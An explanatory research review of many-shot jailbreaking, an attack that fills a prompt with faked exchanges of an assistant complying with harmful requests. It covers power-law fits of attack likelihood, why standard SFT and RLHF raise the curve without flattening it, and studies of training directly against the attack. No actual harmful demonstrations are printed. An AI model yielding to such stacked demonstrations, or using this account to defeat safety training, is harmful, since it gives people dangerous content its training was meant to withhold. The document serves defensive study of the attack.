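# Why supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback do not remove the in-context scaling of jailbreaks

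## Many-shot jailbreaking, safety training and how the two are measured

Many-shot jailbreaking is an attack on AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The attacker fills a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with requests it should refuse, then puts the real request at the end. With enough examples, a model tends to answer a request it would have refused without them. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, which makes the attack harder, but in the main published measurements, adding more examples still helps the attacker.

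### Prediction and learning from the prompt

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a single character. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token in light of all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

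Developers train the network by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make real text as probable as possible. They do this by minimising the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of that probability (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). NLL is also used to measure attacks, as described below.

This first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave one the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplied the right name, then continued with stray facts and fragments of web pages.

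The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a typical window at the start of 2023 held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some held a million or more.

The text in a model's context window can change its behaviour a great deal even though its weights stay fixed. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) give the example of a prompt that lists English words with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word without being told to. Researchers call this in-context learning, and each worked example in the prompt is a demonstration, or shot. The learning lasts only as long as the prompt does. Before models could follow instructions, people usually got them to perform a task by giving demonstrations.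 Lambert puts the customary number in evaluations at three to eight or more, but long context windows have room for hundreds.

### What safety training does

A base model needs further training to become an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers still train the model to predict the next token, but they use requests paired with good answers as the data, so the model learns to produce similar answers.

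Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually follows. People compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use these preference data to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score for how well people would like it. The language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, and an optimiser makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so. In slightly simplified notation, Lambert's objective for this last stage is

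maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the model from which training started. KL divergence measures how much π and π_ref differ in the probabilities they assign, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. The penalty is needed because the reward model only roughly approximates human judgement, and maximizing its score without a penalty leads to answers that score well but that people would judge to be poor. The penalty also means that RLHF moves a model no further from its starting point than the reward justifies.

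The recipe in this form goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Many later models are instead trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly on the human comparisons and needs no separate reward model.

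Models learn to refuse dangerous requests from example answers that decline them, and from raters or reward models that score declining above complying. A refusal is any answer that does not do what the user asked, whatever its tone. Lambert shows versions of one small model, each trained to have a different personality, refusing the same question about buying steroids in sarcastic, gentle and poetic tones. A model that has gone through this training is called an instruct model, and the model it started from is called the base model.

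Here, "standard safety training" means SFT and reinforcement learning on ordinary dialogues, with no many-shot prompts added on purpose. Ordinary data still include some demonstrations. For the first InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to write some prompts as an instruction with several query-and-response pairs, and a model does well on such prompts by picking up the pattern. So the training that teaches refusal may also reward the ability that many-shot jailbreaking exploits.

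### The attack as a case of in-context learning

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines many-shot jailbreaking much as above, as placing many harmful question-and-answer demonstrations before a harmful query so that a safety-trained model answers it. Researchers had already studied the same idea with a handful of demonstrations, but so few usually fail against a well-trained model. The attack became practical only when context windows grew.

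*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) named the attack and reports success against models from several developers. Anthropic's summary calls the attack a special case of in-context learning. The evidence at that point was that, as demonstrations were added, a base model's predictions on six harmless question sets, covering trivia, logic and common sense, improved along the same type of curve that harmful answers follow. Anil and colleagues took this as some evidence of a shared mechanism. That modest reading seems about right, since quite different processes can produce curves of the same shape.

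### Two ways of measuring an attack

The more obvious measure is the attack success rate. Researchers send a model harmful requests and report the share of its answers that a judge scores as harmful. The judge is nearly always software, because expert reading is slow and expensive. The choice of judge affects the result. Early studies searched for stock refusal phrases and counted every answer without one as a success, including refusals in unusual words and answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful.

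Newer judges are better but still uneven. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels on two collections of model answers. One collection had 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and human labellers had marked 73 as real successes. On this collection, the widely used JailbreakBench judge had a precision of 64.7%, so more than a third of the answers it scored as successes were failures by the human labels. The best judge, JADES, wrongly scored 3.9% of the failed answers as successes. Each collection came from a team that had also proposed one of the judges, which might have biased the comparison, but JADES came first on both. False positives inflate the measured success rate, so rates from studies that use different judges are only loosely comparable. It is safer to compare rates within a single study that uses the same judge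 throughout.

Anil and colleagues built their judge by giving Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, about a dozen labelled examples. The judge agreed with human labels on roughly 98% of 2,000 test answers, so success rates of one or two per cent are hard to tell from its mistakes.

The second measure is the NLL of a harmful answer. Researchers fix a particular harmful answer in advance and read off the probability that the model assigns to it after n demonstrations:

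NLL(n) = E[−log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)]

The pairs (qᵢ, aᵢ) are the demonstrations, q* is the final request, a* is the harmful answer to it, and E denotes an average over many such combinations. A lower NLL means the harmful answer is more likely, so the attack is stronger. Measuring the NLL does not require the model to generate answers, so the result is not affected by the randomness of sampling them.

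The two measures can give very different impressions of the same attack. Here are the success rates of Anil and colleagues against Claude 2.0 on requests for violent or hateful material:

| Demonstrations | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% |
| 64 | 13.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% |
| 205 | 39.1% |

The NLL on the same category falls smoothly from the first demonstration to the 64th, the longest prompt in that plot. The harmful answers were therefore getting likelier all along, even though the table shows almost no effect up to 16 demonstrations and then a sudden rise. Somewhere between 16 and 32 demonstrations, they became common enough to turn up regularly in a sample of limited size.

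Suppose, for example, that demonstrations raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a billion to one in a hundred thousand. A researcher who samples 256 answers will almost certainly report a 0% success rate both before and after, but the NLL, in natural logarithms, falls from 20.7 to 11.5. This sensitivity matters a lot in studies of safety training, because training pushes the success rate at small n down to zero, and a researcher who sees only zeros cannot tell whether more demonstrations still have an effect.

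Measuring NLL requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Anil and colleagues left out Google DeepMind's models for this reason. Chen and colleagues, who tested both commercial and open models, relied on success rates scored by the safety classifier LlamaGuard-3.

NLL also measures the probability of only one exact wording. Anil and colleagues sum the NLL over all the tokens of an answer, and on their harmful requests the totals run from about 400 to 560. A probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰ is practically zero, yet the model may well give a harmful answer in one of the many other possible phrasings. The level of NLL is therefore a poor guide to the success rate unless someone has calibrated the two on the same questions. Changes in NLL are more informative. Ackerman and Panickssery divide by the number of tokens, which brings the values down to around 1 and makes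 answers of different lengths easier to compare.

### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that one formula describes how NLL falls as demonstrations accumulate, on all the harmful tasks they tried:

NLL(n) = C · n^(−α) + K

This kind of relation is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. Researchers fit its three parameters to the measured points.

C sets the height of the curve at very few demonstrations, a height that papers call the intercept. At n = 1 the formula gives C + K, so the harmful answer starts out very unlikely in a model with a large C.

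The exponent α determines how fast the NLL falls as the number of demonstrations, n, increases. Each doubling of n multiplies the first term by 2^(−α), which is about 0.71 when α is 0.5 and about 0.84 when α is 0.25. When α is 0, adding demonstrations has no effect on the NLL.

K is the floor that NLL approaches as the number of demonstrations in the prompt grows. Part of K presumably reflects wording, because demonstrations can make compliance likely without making one exact phrasing of it likely.

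When K is zero, the formula gives a straight line on a log-log plot, with slope −α and height log C at n = 1. A positive K bends the line into a curve that flattens towards the right. Fitting a straight line to such a curve, as Ackerman and Panickssery do, gives a slope shallower than −α, so their slopes are not interchangeable with fitted exponents.

The literature is inconsistent about signs. Anil and colleagues call α the slope, although the line falls. They also describe the same effect of training as an increase in the intercept in their text and as a decrease in a figure caption. Ackerman and Panickssery report slopes with their sign, mostly negative before any defence, so a successful defence raises them towards zero. From here on, α is a positive number, the slope is −α, and the intercept is the height of the NLL curve. A higher C, a smaller α and a higher K each make a model safer.

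The formula has one awkward property, which is that it breaks down at n = 0. With no demonstrations n^(−α) is infinite, and yet a bare request is exactly the case for which developers train. Papers often speak of the intercept as the "zero-shot" likelihood, but strictly the plain formula reaches back only to one demonstration. In an appendix Anil and colleagues offer a bounded version:

NLL(n) = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K

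At n = 0 this gives C + K, which is finite. The new constant n_c is roughly the number of demonstrations needed before the curve begins to fall like an ordinary power law. The bounded version fit their data well even at small n, though they concede that the extra parameter might explain some of the good fit.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compares the plain and bounded laws on small networks trained on artificial data. When fitted to every point, the two laws had almost identical errors, 0.0274 for the plain law and 0.0272 for the bounded one. When fitted to only the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest, the bounded law had the larger error, 0.1138 against 0.0621. These results suggest that the bounded law is less reliable for predicting the effect of longer prompts, even though it describes a bare request better.

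### How many demonstrations an attack needs

Suppose an attack starts to work once NLL falls to some threshold τ. Setting the plain formula equal to τ and solving for n takes two steps:

C · n^(−α) = τ − K

n* = (C / (τ − K))^(1/α)

The solution exists only if the threshold τ is above the floor K. Otherwise, no number of demonstrations is enough. For the bounded version, the same steps give n* = n_c · [(C / (τ − K))^(1/α) − 1], which depends on C and α in much the same way.

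The following values are illustrative and come from no real model. The threshold τ is 2 throughout.

| C | α | K | Demonstrations needed, n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1,048,576 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | never reached |
| 8 | 0.5 | 2 | never reached |

Doubling C from 8 to 16 raises the requirement from 16 demonstrations to 64. In general, doubling C multiplies n* by 2^(1/α), which is a factor of 4 when α is 0.5. Anil and colleagues write that a unit increase in the intercept brings an exponential increase in the number of shots. The intercept on their plots is the logarithm of C, so adding to it multiplies C. Halving α squares n*, taking it from 16 to 256 with C at 8. As α approaches zero with C still at 8, n* grows without limit, and at zero the NLL stays at 8 however long the prompt becomes.

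Raising C can stop the attack in practice if n* demonstrations no longer fit into the context window, and Anil and colleagues allow that a higher intercept might be enough for a model with a limited window. But this protection can be lost if the window grows or C falls. By Anthropic's figures, windows grew about 250-fold in little more than a year. Any second technique that halves C, such as another jailbreak used alongside the demonstrations, brings n* back down from 64 to 16.

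For a real model, the threshold has to be estimated from data. Ackerman and Panickssery did this for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, by comparing when it complied and when it refused. On one set of harmful questions, jailbreaks seemed to begin at an NLL of about 1.0 per token. They then extended the fitted line for a version of the model with extra training against the attack, and projected that it would reach this level at around 256 demonstrations. They could not check this projection because that many demonstrations would take some 32,000 tokens, about four times the context window they used.

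The main published measurements show that standard safety training raises C and leaves α almost unchanged. Developers therefore get the change from 16 to 64 in the table, but no movement towards "never reached". The rest of the inquiry concerns why training that makes a harmful answer so much less likely at the outset has so little effect on the rate at which demonstrations make it likely again.

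## Scaling curves measured during standard safety training

The main evidence that standard safety training does not change the exponent comes from one experiment by Anil and colleagues. They took checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from several points in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measured how each one's NLL on harmful answers fell as they added demonstrations. They wanted to test whether developers could stop the attack by putting more computing power and data into their existing training. If so, later checkpoints should give flatter curves than earlier ones.

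### How the team measured the curves

Anil and colleagues added many-shot prompts to the training only in a separate experiment. They do not name the model used for these plots, but Claude 2.0 is the paper's default.

The experiments covered two behaviours, insults and deception. For insults, 568 harmless questions written by people, such as one about Cantonese opera, were each paired with an abusive answer from a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has had no training to refuse. For deception, a helpful-only model wrote about 2,500 questions on matters such as disinformation and fake reviews, along with harmful answers, and the measurements used a sample of 512. Only the deception questions ask for something a model should refuse, since the failure in the insults set lies entirely in the tone of the answer.

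To produce a curve, the team shuffled the question-and-answer pairs into a list and cut overlapping stretches from it, each starting one pair later than the one before. A single pass of the model over a stretch gives the NLL of the first answer after no demonstrations, the second after one, the third after two, and so on. Most answers appear at many different positions, so a difference in NLL between 4 and 32 demonstrations is unlikely to come from easier questions at one of those positions. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that this method reduces variance but adds some bias. Neighbouring points also share most of their data, so a smooth curve is weaker evidence of a good fit than it would be with independent samples.

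The published plots cover three combinations of behaviour and training stage. Their horizontal axes have marks at 2, 8 and 32 demonstrations.

| Behaviour | Training stage | Fraction of training completed, one curve each | Marked range of the NLL axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 100 to 120 |
| Insults | Reinforcement learning | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 | 100 to 160 |
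| Deception | Reinforcement learning | 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 | 510 to 570 |

### Higher curves that still fall

Training raised the curves, so a harmful answer became less likely for a given number of demonstrations. Anil and colleagues call the rise during reinforcement learning dramatic. The curves still fell with more demonstrations, and the researchers report that the exponent α did not decrease during supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They add in a footnote that the floor K did not shift significantly. They do not give fitted values of C, α or K for any checkpoint.

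Training therefore raises C in the formula but leaves α and K roughly unchanged. Because C is multiplied by n^(−α), a given number of demonstrations reduces that term by the same fraction however large C is. Suppose α is 0.5 and K is 0. Going from one demonstration to four lowers the NLL from 8 to 4 for a model with C = 8, and from 16 to 8 for a model that more training has brought to C = 16. The gap between the two models shrinks from 8 at one demonstration to 1 at 64, so the extra training helps less as the prompt gets longer.

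Anil and colleagues conclude that scaling up the same training would make the attack require longer prompts but would not prevent it at every prompt length. They leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning could do better. Ackerman and Panickssery later flattened the slope in a small open model by training it on many-shot prompts, so the constant exponent reflects ordinary training data rather than a limit on fine-tuning in general.

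### The contradictory caption

In the caption to these plots, Anil and colleagues write that the two kinds of training "decrease the intercept of the power law", which conflicts with the main text.

The text correctly reports an increase in the plotted intercept. The vertical axis shows negative log-likelihood (NLL), and according to the same caption, training reduced the probability of harmful behaviour with no demonstrations, so the intercept on the plot has to go up. The confusion probably comes from using "intercept" for two quantities. Just after reporting the increase, the text describes the intercept as the zero-shot likelihood of the bad behaviour, which decreased.

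The April 2024 preprint by Anil and colleagues has the same caption and text, so the mismatch did not come from editing for the conference. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author, writes in his summary that fine-tuning "merely increased the necessary number of shots". This agrees with the main text, because a lower NLL curve would have reduced the number of shots needed.

### Whether reinforcement learning only changed the temperature

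The rise during reinforcement learning could have had a cause unrelated to safety. At every step, a language model gives each possible token a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. A low T concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more evenly. Users can set T when they sample from a model, but training can have the same effect as lowering T by widening the gaps between scores. Researchers call this a change in the model's effective temperature, and reinforcement learning is known to cause it. The model then gives less probability to almost everything except its first choice, whether or not the alternatives are harmful.

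When one token scores far above the others, a token whose score is lower by Δ has an NLL of about Δ/T, where T is the temperature. If Δ is 5, the NLL is about 5 when T is 1 and about 10 when T is 0.5. Halving the temperature therefore roughly doubles the NLL of an answer made up of unlikely tokens. On a log-log plot, doubling every value shifts the curve up without changing its slope, which closely resembles the reported effect of training. The approximation fails once demonstrations have made the harmful tokens the most likely ones. Lowering the temperature then reduces their NLL, and the curve becomes steeper.

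To test this possibility, Anil and colleagues measured Claude 2.0 on the insults set at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9, with up to 32 demonstrations. If reinforcement learning had only sharpened the model, a higher temperature should have lowered the curve to about where it was before that training. The curve was lowest at a temperature of 1.3, but the drop was small compared with the rise during reinforcement learning. Sharpening may therefore explain some of the rise, but probably not most of it.

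A pure change of temperature would multiply the floor K as well as C. The team saw no significant shift in K, which is a further hint that the change was not purely one of temperature, although K is hard to estimate from short prompts. The test is limited to insults, and it applies one temperature to every token, while reinforcement learning may sharpen some kinds of answer more than others. It also bears mainly on the height of the curves and does not explain why the exponent stayed the same.

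### The shared-machinery explanation

Anil and colleagues propose that many-shot jailbreaking depends on mechanisms similar to those of ordinary in-context learning. A base model learns to pick up patterns from its context because this helps it predict text, and a long run of compliant answers is one such pattern. Safety training teaches the model to refuse at the start, but puts little pressure on it to get worse at picking up patterns, a useful skill that some ordinary training examples reinforce. On this view, α reflects how quickly the model learns from its context, a general ability that safety training leaves intact. If so, developers may find it hard to block the attack without also making the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

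The first piece of evidence is the similar curves on the six harmless question sets. Anil and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a model's prediction error on ordinary text fell as a power law in the number of preceding tokens. But the harmless curves come from the base model behind Claude 2.0, whereas the harmful ones come from finished assistants. The team also does not report whether the exponents on harmless and harmful tasks are close.

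A more direct comparison comes from within Claude 2.0, where the NLL curves for violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination and regulated goods had similar exponents, although the answers had little in common. A general learning process would be expected to produce this result, since the subject would hardly affect it. A process specific to overcoming refusals could also produce it, if it worked the same way on all four kinds of request.

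The other evidence comes from model size. Anil and colleagues tested five sizes of model from the Claude 2.0 family, all fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Larger models had larger exponents and needed fewer harmful demonstrations to reach a given probability of success. They also report that larger models learn faster from demonstrations on many tasks. If learning from harmful demonstrations depends on the same ability, we would expect it to speed up with size too.

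An appendix to the same paper makes this evidence look weaker. There the team fits a "double scaling law", in which N is the number of parameters, or adjustable weights, in the model:

NLL(n, N) = C_n · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α_n) + C_N · (1 + N/N_c)^(−α_N)

The first term is the bounded power law without its floor. The second term replaces the floor K and shrinks as the model grows. The exponent for demonstrations, α_n, does not depend on N, so larger models start from a better position but learn from demonstrations at the same rate. This law fit an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two harmless tests, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). It did not seem to hold for questions that test a model for psychopathic traits.

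The exponent grew with model size on harmful behaviour in one model family and stayed constant on two harmless tests in another. Because the families, tasks and formulas all differ, this does not refute the shared-machinery explanation. But larger models do not always learn faster in context, so the explanation cannot depend on that as a general rule.

Even a perfect correlation with model size would leave the cause uncertain. Larger models know more, follow instructions better and predict the wording of long answers better, and any of these could speed up harmful and harmless learning through separate mechanisms. A stronger test would disable the parts of a network that support in-context learning on harmless tasks and check whether the exponent for harmful answers also falls.

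The explanation is also incomplete. Even if the two kinds of learning share mechanisms, a model could still recognise a long run of harmful answers as an attack and refuse more firmly as the run gets longer. Shared mechanisms explain how a model can pick up the pattern of compliance, but not why safety training fails to produce a tendency to refuse that grows strong enough to cancel it.

### Whether ordinary training leaves in-context learning intact

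The explanation assumes that standard training does little damage to in-context learning, but evidence from newer models supports this only in part. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared base and instruct versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. They distinguish between using examples to bring out knowledge a model already has and using them to move it away from its defaults, for instance towards one person's opinions. They call the second use in-context steerability.

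On eight tests of existing knowledge and ability, the instruct models were significantly more accurate than the base models in 8 of 24 comparisons and less accurate in 2. They did much worse on steerability, where accuracy was significantly lower in 35 of 76 comparisons and higher in 7. On the same kind of multiple-choice and numerical tasks, the negative log-likelihood of the right answer was worse in all 50 comparisons for the Gemma and Qwen models.

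Many-shot jailbreaking seems closer to steering, because the demonstrations have to overcome a trained default. Ordinary training might therefore slow the attack down, but the results from Sorensen and colleagues cannot establish this because they are averaged over different numbers of examples. If training moved the curve up without changing its slope, the average NLL would be worse. That would count as a loss of steerability even though the model still learned at the same rate. One of the causes they suggest is that training creates strong priors, or initial expectations, which examples cannot easily override. This would fit a higher intercept, but their averages cannot show whether the exponent also changed.

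### What the training curves leave uncertain

The plots contain fewer independent results than a reader might expect from the general conclusion. Only the deception plot concerns requests that a model should refuse, and its three curves all come from reinforcement learning. For supervised fine-tuning, all the evidence on the exponent comes from insults.

None of the plots includes a curve from before the training stage began. The earliest curves come 10% of the way through supervised fine-tuning and 20% to 30% of the way through reinforcement learning, so the plots would not show a sharp fall in the exponent at the start that then levelled off. The insult curves for reinforcement learning also stop at 80% of the run.

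Anil and colleagues give no error bars. They explain that, with a fixed amount of compute, they thought it more useful to show the same trend on several datasets than to measure one precisely. That choice is reasonable for showing that demonstrations keep working, which is clear from the plots. It is less satisfactory for the claim that an exponent stayed constant, because readers cannot tell how large a change would have gone unnoticed. Outsiders cannot refit the curves because the models, data and code are proprietary.

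The short range of demonstrations adds to the problem, because a change in α can offset a change in K. The three curves below, invented for illustration, agree at 2 and 32 demonstrations to the precision shown.

| α | C | K | NLL at 2 | NLL at 8 | NLL at 32 | NLL at 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60.0 | 100 | 142.4 | 121.2 | 110.6 | 101.9 |
| 0.34 | 66.2 | 90 | 142.4 | 122.9 | 110.6 | 96.4 |
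| 0.09 | 151.7 | 0 | 142.4 | 125.5 | 110.6 | 80.6 |

Between 2 and 32 demonstrations, the first two curves differ by at most about 1.7, or less than 1.5%, even though one exponent is 50% larger than the other. The straight line in the last row, which has no floor, has an exponent of only 0.09. By 1,024 demonstrations, the three predictions are far apart. A moderate fall in α during training could therefore be mistaken for a small change in K, or vice versa. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) shows a similar problem for a different attack, in which the attacker tries many variations of one request. The measured exponent drifts from 0.1 at 2 attempts to above 2 at several hundred, with no sign of settling.

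The curves are also hard to interpret because they track the likelihood of fixed answers written by a different model. Training can make these answers less likely just by changing the model's writing style, and demonstrations from the same source can then make them more likely by teaching the style again. Anil and colleagues suspect a similar drift in another of their training runs, where harmless reference answers also became less likely. Style cannot explain the whole attack, because its judged success rates on Claude 2.0 also rise with the number of demonstrations. But style may affect the fitted values of C and α, and the plots don't separate its effect from that of the answers' harmful content.

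### Evidence from newer training pipelines

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated this experiment by fitting NLL curves at successive checkpoints of a training pipeline from 2025 or 2026, so the central result still depends on one laboratory's models from 2023.

The closest work is *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026), which compares versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations of the assistant complying with harmful requests and a varying number of demonstrations of it helping with harmless ones. Adding harmless demonstrations made the supervised fine-tuned model more likely to comply with a harmful request at the end of the prompt, but this effect disappeared after DPO.

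A standard stage of training therefore changed how the model responded to some demonstrations. But the comparison kept the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, so it cannot show how quickly the model learned from them. It also measured how often the model complied, which can hide changes in the likelihood of rare answers.

Dai and Patel also tested four finished models with 4 to 128 demonstrations in total. In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemma 4 31B, compliance generally rose with the share of demonstrations that were harmful. Compliance stayed low throughout in GPT-OSS-20B, and Dai and Patel suspect that OpenAI trained this model specifically to withstand many-shot attacks. If they are right, its resistance is weak evidence about the effects of standard training.

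In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (October 2026), Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer tracked how models responded to a different kind of context during training. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement over cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism, and at each checkpoint instructed the model to answer from the opposite side. The models followed this instruction less often as training went on, and by the end Llama 3.1 hardly ever did. A little further training on recognising which answer matched which view restored the ability, bringing its success rate on new questions above 90%.

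These results show that training can weaken the influence of the context as well as change the default behavior. They do not contradict the 2023 curves. Dierking and colleagues gave a single instruction rather than a growing series of demonstrations, so they could not measure an exponent. Their training was also deliberately one-sided, while a commercial assistant learns from a broad mixture of tasks.

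Researchers outside the large companies could now repeat the original measurement. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes suitable checkpoints from Olmo 3 7B, a smaller and slightly earlier relative of the model that Dai and Patel used. The checkpoints include the base model and versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The base model's context window of 65,000 tokens is close to the length of the longest harmful prompts that Anil and colleagues tried, about 70,000 tokens. NLL curves from these checkpoints would supply the missing starting point and could cover hundreds of demonstrations, which would make it much easier to tell a change in the exponent from a change in the floor.

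## Training directly on many-shot prompts

Ordinary safety data contain very few long runs of an assistant behaving badly. A model whose refusal training covers only bare requests, or requests after a few normal exchanges, has had no chance to learn that fifty compliant answers in a row should not affect the next one. Under this missing-data explanation, the constant exponent comes from a gap in the training data, not from the training methods. Adding many-shot prompts with safe final answers should therefore flatten the curve, at least at the lengths those prompts cover.

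Three teams have published conflicting results. Anil and colleagues trained Claude models on many-shot prompts, and the exponent did not change. Meta reported that similar training had largely neutralised the attack in Llama 3. Ackerman and Panickssery later found that a small Llama 3.1 model was still easy to jailbreak with demonstrations, but that training it on about 4,000 more examples flattened most of its curves. Panickssery worked on both the first and third studies.

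### Anthropic's training on up to ten demonstrations

For supervised fine-tuning, Anil and colleagues built a dataset in which the final answer is always benign, whatever comes before it. Each prompt had one to ten demonstrations, followed by a final question. The demonstration questions, the demonstration answers and the final question could each be benign or harmful, which makes eight kinds of prompt. Four of these contain harmful answers. The team included the other four so that the model would keep its ability to use a long context.

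They then measured the NLL of fixed answers after 1 to 30 demonstrations, at five points in a training run of about 1.07 billion tokens. As training went on, harmful answers became less likely and the curves rose, but the exponent was "largely unaffected". This was true of harmful answers to both harmful and harmless questions.

The curves for benign answers did flatten. After enough training, their slope approached zero, meaning that benign demonstrations no longer made a benign answer more likely. A simpler explanation than a loss of in-context learning is that the model had already learned from training what the benign answers in this dataset looked like, so the demonstrations added little new information. It had acquired a strong default but had not learned to disregard demonstrations that contradicted it.

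For reinforcement learning, the team started from a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet undergone it. They kept the usual mixture of dialogues but replaced its harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to ten demonstrations, so that the reward model could penalise any harmful answers the model wrote in response. After 200 steps, the curve for harmful answers was higher, but its exponent was the same. Raising the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of the mixture made no qualitative difference, so dilution by the other data is unlikely to explain the unchanged exponent.

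But prompts this short may not have taught the model much about resisting demonstrations. In the same team's tests of the finished Claude 2.0, eight demonstrations produced harmful answers to at most 1.2% of requests in any of the four categories of harmful request. Reinforcement learning can penalise only the answers a model writes. If the model in training was nearly as robust, it rarely wrote harmful answers to such requests, so it was rarely penalised for them. The starting model had been through less safety training, so it probably gave harmful answers more often, but Anil and colleagues do not say how often.

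Supervised fine-tuning has a related weakness because its loss counts every token of the benign answer. The NLL of these answers totals roughly 240 to 320, and most of that must come from wording, since the first few words usually determine whether an answer helps or declines. A model can therefore reduce its loss a great deal by learning how the reference answers are written, while its response to a run of bad examples hardly changes. The flat benign curves are consistent with this explanation, although nobody has tested it directly.

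Anil and colleagues report only NLL for these specially trained models, not how often they gave harmful answers. The training may well have prevented most jailbreaks at 30 demonstrations. The curves contradict the idea that any amount of many-shot data is enough, but the training prompts may have been too short. The team also does not rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would work. By its standard, a lasting fix has to reduce the exponent or raise the floor K on harmful tasks.

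### Meta's claim about 256 demonstrations

Meta used targeted training in a product. Its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), states that models with long context windows are vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking unless developers take specific measures. Meta therefore fine-tuned its models on examples of safe behaviour following demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Meta reports that this training greatly reduced the rate of unsafe answers, "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks even for 256-shot attacks". False refusals increased little or not at all, and most measures of helpfulness showed almost no loss.

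If that is right, it is the strongest result in favour of the missing-data explanation. But Meta does not disclose how many such examples it used or how many demonstrations they contained, and it gives no curve from which to estimate a slope. A low rate of unsafe answers at 256 demonstrations is equally compatible with a flat curve and with a falling curve that started high enough. The benchmark is internal, and Meta acknowledges in a footnote that outsiders cannot reproduce the numbers.

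Meta's test may also have been easier for a model to resist than the usual attack, because the fictitious chat history of unsafe exchanges ended with an unrelated request. Anil and colleagues found that demonstrations about discrimination alone failed to produce harmful answers about deception, while demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as matching ones. How hard Meta's test was therefore depends on how varied its chat histories were, which the report does not describe.

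Later tests of released Llama models are hard to reconcile with "neutralizing". When Ackerman and Panickssery gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 48 demonstrations of harmful answers, it answered 44% to 46% of harmful requests inappropriately on one question set, depending on the judge. With 48 demonstrations of insults, it insulted the user almost every time. Dai and Patel found that the same model complied more often as the share of harmful demonstrations grew.

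Some of this gap may be due to model size. Meta's published safety results concentrate on its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, and it reports that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data to reach comparable safety. The insults are a separate matter because the questions are harmless, so training aimed at dangerous requests may never have covered them.

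Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested much longer prompts on models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They placed 50 clearly harmful requests after contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and repeated each test with five different orders of the examples. When the opening instruction was harmless, the models mostly resisted, though attacks succeeded more often near the maximum length. When the instruction was to play a secret role, the attack success rate peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell, and recovered near the end of the context window.

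Most of Kim and colleagues' experiments used the secret-role instruction, so they show the combined effect of two jailbreaks and do not directly contradict Meta, which mentions no such instruction. They do reveal a problem with stating the claim as a number of demonstrations. The researchers filled the same window with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples and found that success depended mainly on the number of tokens. A set of 256 demonstrations takes up about 16,000 tokens with their shortest examples and about 64,000 with the middle set, and it does not fit in the window with the longest. A model could therefore pass a test at 256 short demonstrations and still fail with fewer, longer ones.

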